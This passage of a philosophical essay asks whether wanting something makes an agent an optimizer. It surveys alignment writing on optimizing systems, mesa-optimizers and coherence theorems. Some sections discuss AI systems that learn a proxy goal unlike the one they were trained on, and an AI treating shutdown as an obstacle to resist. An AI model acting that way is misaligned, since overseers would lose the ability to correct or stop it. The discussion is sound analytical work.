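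Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, discusses people who want something to happen without their doing anything about it, such as a parent who wants a child to pass her exams on her own. Wall argues that this desire still involves a disposition to act, even though acting on it seems to defeat it. What the parent wants rules out writing the child's answers, but not keeping the house quiet or making sure she gets breakfast, because she would still have passed on her own. A parent who does these things is steering the future, whereas someone who wants a committee to choose them without any effort on their part, and who does nothing, is not.

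### Weakness and mistakes

The second premise requires ability and roughly true beliefs. Suppose the plot has a 1 percent chance of getting a house if the owner does nothing. With savings and a sound plan, she might raise this to 60 percent. If she has the same desire but is penniless and no bank will lend to her, she might raise it only to 1.1 percent. She still steers, but too weakly for anyone to notice. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky makes the similar point that an AI system with very little ability to steer the future can't do much good or harm, whatever it prefers.

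False beliefs can be worse than weakness because they can lead an agent to steer away from its own target. If the owner thinks planning officers respond well to threats, trying harder will make the house less likely to be built. By Stalnaker's definition she still wants the house, because the threats would work if her beliefs were true.

Only her beliefs about what her actions will lead to matter. She can be wrong about the age of the Earth and still get a house built. She may not need true beliefs at the start, as long as she notices when something fails. If her first threat gets her application rejected and she tries an apology instead, she is already steering better.

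### Conflicting and changing desires

Someone who wants to stay in bed but gets up to make breakfast isn't steering towards staying in bed, however often they think about it. On the action-based account, one desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on the first when they can't satisfy both. If a desire is always weaker than the desires it conflicts with, the agent never acts on it. So the future an agent steers towards, if any, depends on all their desires together.

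How hard someone steers can change without any change in their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who does more for a child's welfare when cheerful and wide awake than when sad or sleepy, without caring any more about the child.

If preferences run in a circle, there may be nothing to steer towards. Yudkowsky gives an example from evolution: one variant of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. He doesn't count this as optimization because the population keeps changing but makes no progress. However, preferences can easily look circular when they aren't. One reader of *Optimization* imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner will choose differently each time because he is no longer hungry after eating.

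Desires also change over time. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), nostalgebraist asks why so many alignment writers expect an advanced AI to have a single final goal that never changes and controls everything else it does. Humans have no such "wrapper" around their abilities. They can plan and reason about means and ends in many areas, but their goals shift, and they often welcome this. The question matters to nostalgebraist because an AI without a wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, as people are, which might make it easier to align.

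Someone whose goals change still steers the future while each goal lasts. Suppose that for two years a landowner wants a house on her land, and for the next two she wants a meadow there instead. She builds the house and then pulls it down. She was an optimizer during both periods, but over the four years she has spent a lot of money and her land is roughly as it was at the start.

In a reply to nostalgebraist's post, Rob Bensinger argued that agents like this have a reason to make their goals stable. He imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two may agree on a compromise, so that one doesn't keep turning a switch on while the other keeps turning it off. He thinks goals tend to become more stable over time because stable optimizers steer the future more effectively.

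This is a reason to expect some pressure towards fixed goals, but we can't tell from it how strong the pressure is. People bind their future selves by signing mortgages and joining pension schemes, but they mostly leave themselves free to want something else later.

Quintin Pope, who also answered the post, thinks values depend heavily on the situation and that new situations can require new values. Someone who values being nice and not stealing may find that these values don't help them choose between charities. They might adopt utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being, and then modify it wherever it conflicts with the values they already had. If Pope is right, a change in values can help an agent steer in situations its old values didn't cover.

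### Desires about one's own conduct

Suppose the owner could stop two rival developers from telling five lies by telling one lie herself. If she wants there to be fewer lies in the world, she should tell it. If she wants not to be the one who lies, she should refuse, even though more lies will result.

The encyclopedia describes a related kind of desire, which it calls a *realizer* desire. Someone woken by a drunk in the street may want not to yell at him because they want to be civil. Keeping quiet is itself a way of being civil, rather than a means of becoming civil later.

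A desire not to lie mostly restricts how its holder steers towards other things. The owner still wants planning permission, but she looks for honest ways to get it. We can test what she wants by asking whether she would lie today to avoid having to lie three times tomorrow. If she would, her target is a future in which she has told few lies, and she is steering her own conduct towards it. If she wouldn't, her desire is only about whether she lies now, and it doesn't give her a future to steer towards. We could count not having just lied as an outcome she prefers, but then it is hard to think of any behaviour that wouldn't count as steering.

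Keeping a promise can involve a lot of steering. Someone who has promised her neighbour that an old oak will survive building work may have to move the foundations, argue with the builder and fence off the roots. But if she cares about keeping her own word, she won't break this promise to make two other people keep theirs.

### Settling for good enough

An optimizer also doesn't have to look for the best possible outcome. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He thought people and firms often have to do this because they lack the time and information to compare every option.

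Suppose there are a hundred builders, and the owner would be equally happy with any of the best ten. If she checks them in random order and hires the first acceptable one, she will check about nine on average. Someone who wants the very best builder has to check all hundred. The owner still steers the future, but towards a larger target. A random choice has a one in ten chance of satisfying her, so she scores 3.3 bits of optimization power, compared with 6.6 bits for the person who finds the single best.

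An agent can have a modest goal and still put endless effort into it. Suppose the owner only wants a house, however plain, to stand on the plot. If she maximizes the chance of this, she always has more to do. Once the chance reaches 95 percent, she can hire a second builder in case the first one fails, then a night guard, then a lobbyist to get the planning office abolished. A satisficer who considers 95 percent good enough would stop before hiring any of them.

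Satisficing can still be unsafe, since the first acceptable plan she thinks of might be to bribe the planning office. Another answer to nostalgebraist's post suggests that a satisficer can examine how it makes decisions and be content not to change anything. This seems right, but it might be equally content to turn itself into a maximizer, since that would be good enough too.

### Wanting in the behavioural sense

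Nate Soares starts instead with what an agent manages to do. When he wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in November 2023, AI systems were poor at long projects such as novel large-scale engineering. People were also asking why language models didn't seem to want much, even though some alignment researchers had expected AI to pursue goals. Soares replied that the systems' weakness at long projects and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

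Soares argues that long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that switches to a new target whenever this happens will rarely finish, so to succeed reliably it has to keep returning to the original one. Soares calls this wanting in the *behaviourist sense*, and he and Yudkowsky later used "wants" similarly in the supplement to their book. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might begin to talk about its goals if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

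Soares admits that this seems almost tautological. His other claims are more controversial. He thinks an AI trained to achieve one thing may end up wanting another, just as humans evolved to leave many descendants but invented birth control. He also thinks an AI that is good at overcoming obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

In the comments on Soares's post, one reader questioned the example of birth control. An Egyptian medical papyrus from around 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes, so an observant alien might never have thought humans were trying to have as many descendants as possible. If so, the mismatch was visible very early, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to spot a similar mismatch in a machine.

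The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more serious objection. A system that is good at finding the action that would produce the most of one thing may be just as good at doing so for another, without wanting either. If it "wants" something only in the sense that it suggests good strategies when asked, people can change what it wants by asking for something else. Soares's warnings are about an AI whose wants people can't control. Christiano thought much of the argument's force came from switching between these two meanings of "want".

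One response is that the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A language model might have no desires by itself, while a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action, and then carries that action out, keeps returning to the same target. This seems right, because the combined system steers even if anyone can change its goal by editing a line of text. A taxi driver likewise has to steer, even though the passenger chooses the destination. Christiano's objection is still important, because a system that people can easily redirect is much less dangerous than one that resists.

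Another reader pointed out that a chess program does nothing if someone tips over the board. If the program wants to win, then wanting tells us little about how a machine will behave in the real world. If it doesn't, then machines can make long plans without wanting anything. The best answer is to specify what the program steers. A chess program like Deep Blue steers the position in the game, but not what happens in the room, which it has no information about.

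Several readers thought a machine that only answers questions could design a fusion power plant without wanting anything in Soares's sense. Others doubted that this would make it safe. To produce a working design, the machine would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans, so it might think much like an agent that builds the plant itself. Whether it wants anything in the behavioural sense would then depend partly on whether anyone had connected it to the outside world.

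One critic tried to make the disagreement testable. He gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He also expected that AI could do this without having general goals that it pursued across different situations. But a clear result on the novels would not have settled the argument, because nobody had agreed on how to tell whether the system that wrote them was still just a tool.

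A later review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* suggests one way an AI could do long tasks without becoming dangerous. It could want to finish the task but care more about acting with integrity when the two conflict. The owner who gives up her planning permission because she won't lie for it is similar. She is good at pursuing her long-term goal, but there are things she won't do to achieve it.

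### A narrower claim

A desire about the future makes an agent an optimizer if the agent acts on it and has enough ability and accurate enough beliefs to make the desired outcome more likely. The agent still counts as an optimizer if it steers weakly, briefly, or over only a small part of the world.

Most people meet these conditions when they make lunch. An AI that would pursue a single goal forever, whatever the consequences, is a much more specific kind of optimizer. To show that an AI will be like that, we would need further reasons to think that its goal will last and concerns the wider world, that the AI won't settle for a good enough result, and that it won't have other desires that hold it back.

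## Can something be an optimizer without wanting anything?

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair writes, "If you have desires for the future, then you are an optimizer." But Altair doesn't believe that every optimizer has desires, and neither did Yudkowsky in 2008, when he spoke of "optimization processes" partly to include natural selection.

Suppose a hospital treats an infection with an antibiotic. Most of the bacteria die, but a few have a protective mutation, and their descendants spread through the ward. If the doctors switch to a second drug, bacteria that resist that one may spread too. A population in which nearly every cell resists the drug would be very unlikely without selection, and we can predict it without tracking individual cells. But no bacterium wants this outcome, and the doctors are trying to prevent it.

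Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits requires an ordering of outcomes. Evolution has no mind to hold one, so in *Optimization* he allows the ordering to be implicit. Altair goes further and drops the word "preference" because it suggests an agent with a ranking in its mind. When objects roll into a crater, for example, outcomes are ordered by depth.

Yudkowsky's more recent wording is harder to reconcile with this. LessWrong's wiki entry on optimization, which he edited in May 2026, describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans it predicts will hit an improbable target. Natural selection doesn't make predictions, so the entry, read literally, excludes it, even though Yudkowsky chose the older phrase to include it.

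### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* without referring to wanting. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of arrangements, the *target set*, from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It must keep doing so when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes everything involved. When a team is building a house, the system consists of the builders, their food, the bricks and the site. If someone knocked down a wall at night, the builders would rebuild it the next day.

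One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It keeps a current estimate, *x*, and adjusts it repeatedly to make this quantity smaller:

(*x*<sup>2</sup> − 2)<sup>2</sup>

The quantity (*x*<sup>2</sup> − 2)<sup>2</sup> is zero when *x*<sup>2</sup> is 2. Its slope is 4*x*(*x*<sup>2</sup> − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the estimate. If it starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates rise towards 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 7 halfway through, the next step takes it to 5.68, and later steps bring it back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable while they were running.

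Flint says the first estimate can be any number, which isn't quite right. The program settles on −1.41421, the other root, if the first estimate is negative. It stops at once if the estimate is zero, and if the estimate is 100 it overshoots further with every step until the numbers are too big for the computer. But this fits his general picture, in which every basin has an edge and a system dies, in his terms, when a disturbance carries it past that edge.

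A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, because it rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it up the slope. But a fence across the slope will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the target stays the same, but the system can cope with many more disturbances. The robot can lift the ball over the fence, for example. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the lone ball near the weak end.

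A tree grows towards full size from a seed or a sapling, and keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. It may even sprout a new trunk after someone fells it. The branches will end up in different places, but the target set includes every shape that a full-grown tree could have. Billiard balls rolling on a table aren't an optimizing system, because there is no particular arrangement to which they return. If someone moves one, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite isn't an optimizing system either, since it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

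Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects, including robustness and duality. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase, but not for a tree. The tree's DNA is hard to single out as the optimizer because there is a copy in every cell, and it does nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't make an individual tree grow.

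*Retargetability* is whether a tiny change could give the system a different target without making it less effective. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the vase to another room. No such change would make the ball roll to a spot halfway up the slope. The tree is in between, since making it grow leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once. The robot's flexibility also makes it fragile, because a single wrong bit in its memory could stop it working or make it push the ball uphill.

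### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint tested his definition on two difficult cases from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). Filan, another alignment researcher, was arguing against definitions under which a system optimizes something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system, or with a random replacement. He counts Yudkowsky's definition among them.

Filan's first case, which he credits to the alignment researcher Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle. But the cap is only a rigid object, and its designer is the one who wanted the water to stay in. Filan admits that this is the weaker case. Yudkowsky could reply that it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something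 with a goal.

The second case is Filan's own liver, which is complex. If it disappeared, he would die and his bank balance would fall. Given how the rest of his body works, it's hard to imagine his liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. Under the definition, his liver is therefore an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, which is absurd.

One reader suggested saying that caps and livers are "downstream" of an optimizer, meaning that something else optimized for what they achieve. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader proposed that an optimizer must sense something, have at least two ways to act, and connect what it senses to how it acts so that things tend to improve by some measure. This definition works better, because the cap senses nothing and the liver, though it responds to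 the state of the blood, has no information about the bank account. However, the same reader accepted that bubbles rising through water might qualify.

Flint answers that a bottle with a cap isn't an optimizing system because nothing moves from a large set of arrangements into a smaller one. The water starts in the bottle and stays there. If a drop lands on the table, it has no tendency to go back.

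His answer about the liver is more radical. He agrees that a person trying to make money forms an optimizing system together with the economy, but he doesn't think we can always ask which part does the optimizing. He compares that question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it doesn't give Filan the definition he wanted, one that would let an engineer inspect a program and tell whether it contains an optimizer before running it. *Optimizer*, an entry in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, suggests changing one region of a system. If the optimization stops, that is evidence that the region is the optimizer. But the liver would pass this test, since its owner couldn't earn money without it.

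Retargetability is a better test. Damage to a man's liver can stop him making money, but no change to his liver would make him equally good at giving it away, whereas a change to his brain might. Flint suggests that changes of this kind may point to something like an agent. If so, we can say that the brain does the optimizing and the liver keeps it alive, though some systems, such as trees, have no part that does the optimizing.

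Filan later found a case with the opposite problem. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go, choosing each move to improve his chances. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or dies. Filan is trying to win, and is good at it, but his side would be more likely to win without him, so comparing outcomes with and without him suggests that he is making things worse.

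This is a problem for anyone who defines steering as making an outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been. The obvious fix is to choose a baseline in which nobody takes over, but that means deciding in advance that Shin doesn't count. A commenter suggested instead that Filan's goal might be to win the game himself, in which case Shin's help would be no use to him. Flint's definition works without either change, at least against a weaker opponent, because Filan keeps heading for a win whatever his opponent plays.

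### Rotting leaves and blunt knives

Flint's definition may include too much. Almost any fallen leaf will turn into soil, and almost any kitchen knife will become blunt with use, then blunt again after someone sharpens it. Even the billiard table qualifies as an optimizer if the target is for all the balls to stop, wherever they are.

One reply is that these targets aren't small. Flint makes this point about the universe as a whole, which drifts towards disorder. Since nearly all possible arrangements of matter are disordered, the target set takes up almost the entire basin. Similarly, the same atoms can form soil in far more ways than they can form a leaf.

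This reply would also exclude the ball in the valley. As the ball slows down, its energy turns into heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread that energy among the molecules of the ball and the grass than to keep the ball moving. A growing tree gives off heat too. To count the ball and the tree as optimizers, we have to measure the size of the target using only some variables, such as the ball's position. But then someone else can choose the leaf's colour as the variable, and since most green leaves eventually turn yellow, the leaf would count as an optimizer too.

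It is better to count these cases as extremely weak optimizers. The knife stays sharp in a drawer but can't get itself out, whereas a good robot will look for the ball if someone hides it. *Defining optimization*, on Dovetail's wiki, likewise counts simple systems that settle into a target as optimizers but considers agents the more interesting kind. It also says that the field has no accepted formal definition yet.

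Altair gave a similar answer when a reader suspected that a solar flare would meet his definition. He said it probably would, but that he wants to understand optimization before moving on to agency, which requires more. He expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents.

A critical reviewer of Flint's essay points out that if we use the word this broadly, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from those for AI. The reviewer thinks this usage leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its target without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball can only roll downhill.

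### Search on the inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a much narrower definition. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective, and if it explicitly represents that objective. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, however well it keeps the water in, because it doesn't run such a search.

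Hubinger and colleagues chose this definition because of how engineers make neural networks. The training process is an optimizer, since it searches for settings of a network's internal numbers that make the network do well at some task. The resulting network may be like the bottle cap, a product of optimization that does no optimizing. But it could contain its own search, with its own objective. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they translate as "below".

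The two objectives may differ. Suppose engineers train an AI agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will do equally well. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

On this definition, most organisms aren't optimizers. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a plant only follows rules of thumb that evolution selected and isn't trying to achieve anything. Humans do search for ways to reach their goals, which is how they came to build computers. But Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to push consistently towards an unsafe objective, which is what worries them.

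In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) objects that the definition leaves out powerful systems that don't search. He divides optimization into *selection* and *control*. A selection process tries many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. A control process gets only one run, and each step affects what it can do next. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection* (2024) contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back, so they could look for the target one place at a time.

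The woman who wants a house on her plot does both. She can compare forty designs on paper and discard thirty-nine, but she can build only one house there, and laying the foundations rules out some of the designs.

The strength of selection is easier to measure, because we can compare the final choice with a random candidate from the same list. A controller takes only one path, so we have to imagine the others, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

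Demski goes through a series of systems, from a bottle cap to a chess program, and thinks they become like agents somewhere before the chess program. A bottle cap has no sensors and no way to act. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, except that its target isn't stored in any one place. A guided missile may keep track of where its target is, but it probably steers by formulas instead of comparing plans. A chess program has to control a real game, in which it can't take moves back, and it does this by searching through imaginary games.

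He also thinks a trained AI system that did no searching could still push hard towards something its makers didn't want, although it wouldn't explicitly plan to betray them. This is a good reason not to reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search. The narrower definition is still useful to an engineer examining a network who needs to know what to look for.

### Five cases compared

The columns of the table apply the criteria of Yudkowsky, Flint, Hubinger and colleagues and Demski, in that order.

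| Case | Produces results that would be unlikely by chance? | Returns to a target after disturbances? | Searches under an objective it represents? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but only slightly | Yes, together with the heater and the room | No | Control |
| Tree | Yes | Yes | No | Control |
| Evolution | Yes | Yes, if conditions stay similar | It searches, but represents no objective | Selection |
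| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within the game | Yes | Control, with selection inside |
| Person building a house | Yes | Yes, together with the plot and materials | Yes, at least some of the time | Control, with selection inside |

Evolution is the hardest case to classify. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimizer that produced human brains, much as training produces a neural network, although nothing in nature stores the objective of leaving more descendants. They offer the comparison only as an "evocative analogy".

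The first two columns alone show that a system can steer without wanting anything, since nobody thinks a thermostat wants the room to be 20 degrees. The narrowest definition excludes the thermostat and the tree but includes the chess program. The program wants to win in Soares's behavioural sense, but few people would say it has a desire in the everyday sense.

### What desire adds

Desire is therefore one of several ways to steer the future. It differs from the others partly in where the goal is held. The goal of keeping water in a bottle belongs to the people who make and use the cap, and it would disappear if they all died. When a woman wants a house, the goal is part of her, so if the council buys her plot for a road, she can take her plans to another town.

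She can also change what she wants without losing her skills. If she decides she would prefer a meadow, she will still be good at borrowing money and dealing with the planning office. The ball and the tree can't do this. Evolution can, in a way. Breeders produced both greyhounds and dachshunds by changing which dogs had puppies, but the breeders chose the new target, and the dogs didn't have to want longer or shorter legs.

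The most important difference is that someone with a desire can pursue it in ways that neither they nor their ancestors have tried. In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, Raymond Douglas (2026) distinguishes behaviour that is good at achieving something because selection favoured it from behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve it, and warns against confusing the two. Both can look equally purposeful until conditions change.

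Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For millions of years this usually led them to the sea, but on a beach with a lit road behind it, they can crawl onto the road and be run over. Selection might eventually produce turtles that ignore street lamps, but only after a great many had died. A person who wanted to reach the sea would turn round as soon as she saw she had gone the wrong way.

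This kind of prediction doesn't require feelings. A chess program finds moves that nobody has played before, though only on a chessboard. It has its own target, which is separate from its skill, so a programmer could make it play to lose by changing the objective and leaving the search alone. A machine that could find new ways to reach a target in the wider world would steer the future much as a person with a desire does, whether or not we said it had a desire.

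## Does the claim say anything, if some goal fits every behaviour?

A tree or a thermostat can steer without wanting anything. But if nobody has to feel a goal or write it down, an observer can make one up. Suppose a man wanders around an overgrown plot, and whenever he reaches a bush he tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. We could claim that his goal was to walk exactly that path, and that he achieved it perfectly. If we can invent a goal like this for any behaviour, we learn nothing about a thing by calling it an optimizer.

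In the comments on *Optimization* in 2008, Robin Hanson pointed out that unless we narrow down the possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimizing some of them. He also found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice.

### A goal for every behaviour

The trick takes one line. Let *h*<sub>0</sub> be the complete history of the man's afternoon, including every step he took and everything that happened around him. Then give him this utility function:

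*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*<sub>0</sub>, and 0 otherwise

Any other walk would have scored 0, so he did as well as possible. A stone that lay on the plot all afternoon also maximized a utility function, one that gives 1 to the history in which it lay there. If chance affects which history occurs, we can give 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it would in fact do in the circumstances. Its behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible.

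The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in his essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), summarizes his argument that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between maximizing a utility function and being goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above all others.

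Shah was criticizing a common argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The argument is roughly that a capable AI won't make choices that are wasteful by its own standards, and that anything that avoids such choices behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The conclusion is that the AI will pursue goals and probably try to gain power. That conclusion doesn't follow if even a stone maximizes expected utility. Shah still thinks people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, but he thinks we need other reasons to expect this.

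One way to block the trick is to make utility depend only on the final state of the world, not on how it got there. The man's goal would then have to be about where he stood at the end of the afternoon. But this rules out some ordinary goals. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot won't be satisfied if a helicopter drops her at the top. Letting utility depend on the whole history would allow for her goal, but then some utility function fits any behaviour.

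### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known mathematical result in this debate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed cabin is a lottery with only one outcome. The theorem applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
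- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, doesn't reverse a preference. A woman who prefers a house to a cabin must also prefer a coin toss between a house and a bare plot to a coin toss between a cabin and a bare plot.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

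An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The plot owner's utilities for the bare plot, the cabin and the house are such numbers.

The theorem is useful because it lets us describe a huge number of choices briefly. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs, but a complete and transitive agent's choices between them fit into one ranked list of 100. There are infinitely many lotteries over the same outcomes, yet 100 numbers are enough to determine every choice between them. But the theorem doesn't limit which numbers we choose or what can count as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, we can still give 1 to the man's walk and 0 to every other history.

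Yudkowsky and Soares apply the theorem only to efficient agents. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they count an agent as inefficient, roughly, if it wastes money or passes up free money, where money can stand for any resource. They give the example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing, and the fox refuses out of pride. The fox is inefficient either way, because he should have accepted if he wanted the grapes and wasted energy jumping for them if he didn't.

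Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that no "simple, time-independent" utility function represents the fox's behaviour. They need the word "simple" because a complicated utility function could. For example, the fox might greatly value a history in which he jumps three times and then insults the fruit.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should meet the four conditions. The usual argument is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose the owner is choosing between three house plans, one with a garage, one with a veranda and one with a cellar. She prefers the garage to the cellar, the veranda to the garage, and the cellar to the veranda. She would pay £100 each time to swap to a plan she prefers.

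She starts with the cellar. The architect charges her £100 to change to the garage, £100 to change to the veranda and £100 to change back to the cellar. She has her original plan and is £300 poorer. Ten rounds would cost her £3,000. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

However, the loss disappears if we assume she has a different goal. Perhaps she enjoys meetings with architects, or wants to have each plan in turn. Then she has paid £300 for a month she enjoyed. A money pump shows that something has gone wrong only if we already know that she cares about the plan and the money, and not about the swapping.

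Preferences like these are always possible in theory, but an AI system is unlikely to acquire them if its developers train it by grading results. A system that wastes its budget going round in circles gets a low grade, and training makes that behaviour rarer. Natural selection has a similar effect on animals. This is a better reason than the theorem to expect goals about outcomes, but it depends on the training, and would not apply to a system trained to take random actions.

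Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She holds that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will do worse by its own standards in at least some situations, although those situations may never arise. But being consistent also takes time and effort. If the owner had to give consistent scores to every possible door handle, the time she spent would be a greater loss than anything a dishonest salesman could take from her. So an agent might be better off correcting only the inconsistencies that lead to large losses.

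### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Alignment writers had often claimed that certain theorems show an agent must either be representable as maximizing expected utility or be liable to choose *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the results they cited and found none that shows this.

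The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Neither does Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Other proofs show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but these proofs constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

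Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when offered two things, because there are two ways to prefer neither. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and an extra dollar in one pot will make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer it. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out.

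The standard money pump against gaps works in two steps. Suppose the agent starts with the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it might swap the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the same egg with a small scratch, so it might then swap the album for the scratched egg. It now has a scratched egg when it could have kept the unscratched one.

But nothing forces the agent to make both swaps. It can adopt a rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the perfect egg, it will refuse the scratched one and keep the album. The rule never requires it to go against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. If it doesn't know which trades are coming, we can blame any loss on its ignorance.

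A simpler rule, which Thornley credits to John Wentworth, is to trade only for something the agent strictly prefers. This rule also avoids the scratched egg, but it can miss a gain. Suppose the agent can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Since it has no preference between the egg and the album, it refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposes a stronger money pump, which relies on the principle that only the options still ahead can affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley replies that even if this principle is a rule of rationality, we have little reason to think an advanced AI would follow it. An AI that remembered the egg it gave up would be safe from the pump.

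Several readers disagreed with Thornley's title. One compared it to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. The same reader asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful AI with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that he was using other authors' definition, and didn't object to the weaker claim that some theorems are *relevant* to coherence.

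Another reply is that memory might make up for the agent's incomplete preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg for the album, it will refuse every egg it likes less than the original. After enough choices, an outsider might be unable to tell it from an agent with complete preferences. But the agent might also turn down the original egg plus a dollar, and that would still reveal a difference.

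Thornley seems right about the theorems, and this could matter in practice. He thinks a preferential gap might help keep an AI from resisting shutdown, since an AI with no preference about when people switch it off has less reason to interfere. But agents with gaps can still steer. If the owner can't compare a house with a wildflower meadow but prefers both to brambles, she will still clear the brambles, and we can reasonably expect them to be gone by the summer.

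### When a goal earns its place

None of this explains why we attribute a goal to a builder but not to a stone. Yudkowsky answered Hanson with his usual test, whether a goal helps us predict what will happen. He connected this to a version of Occam's razor called *minimum message length*. The best explanation is the one that lets us send the shortest message that completely describes what happened, and that message has to include a description of the goal.

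Suppose a taxi passes 100 junctions, with two equally likely exits at each. A message listing its turns takes 100 bits. If the recipient has a map, we can instead say that the driver is heading for the station and list only the turns where she leaves the best route. Picking out one destination from 1,024 takes 10 bits. We might need another 4 bits to say how reliably she follows the best route, say at 95 junctions in 100. Listing the five exceptions efficiently takes about 29 bits. The total is about 43 bits, so supposing that she has a goal saves about 57.

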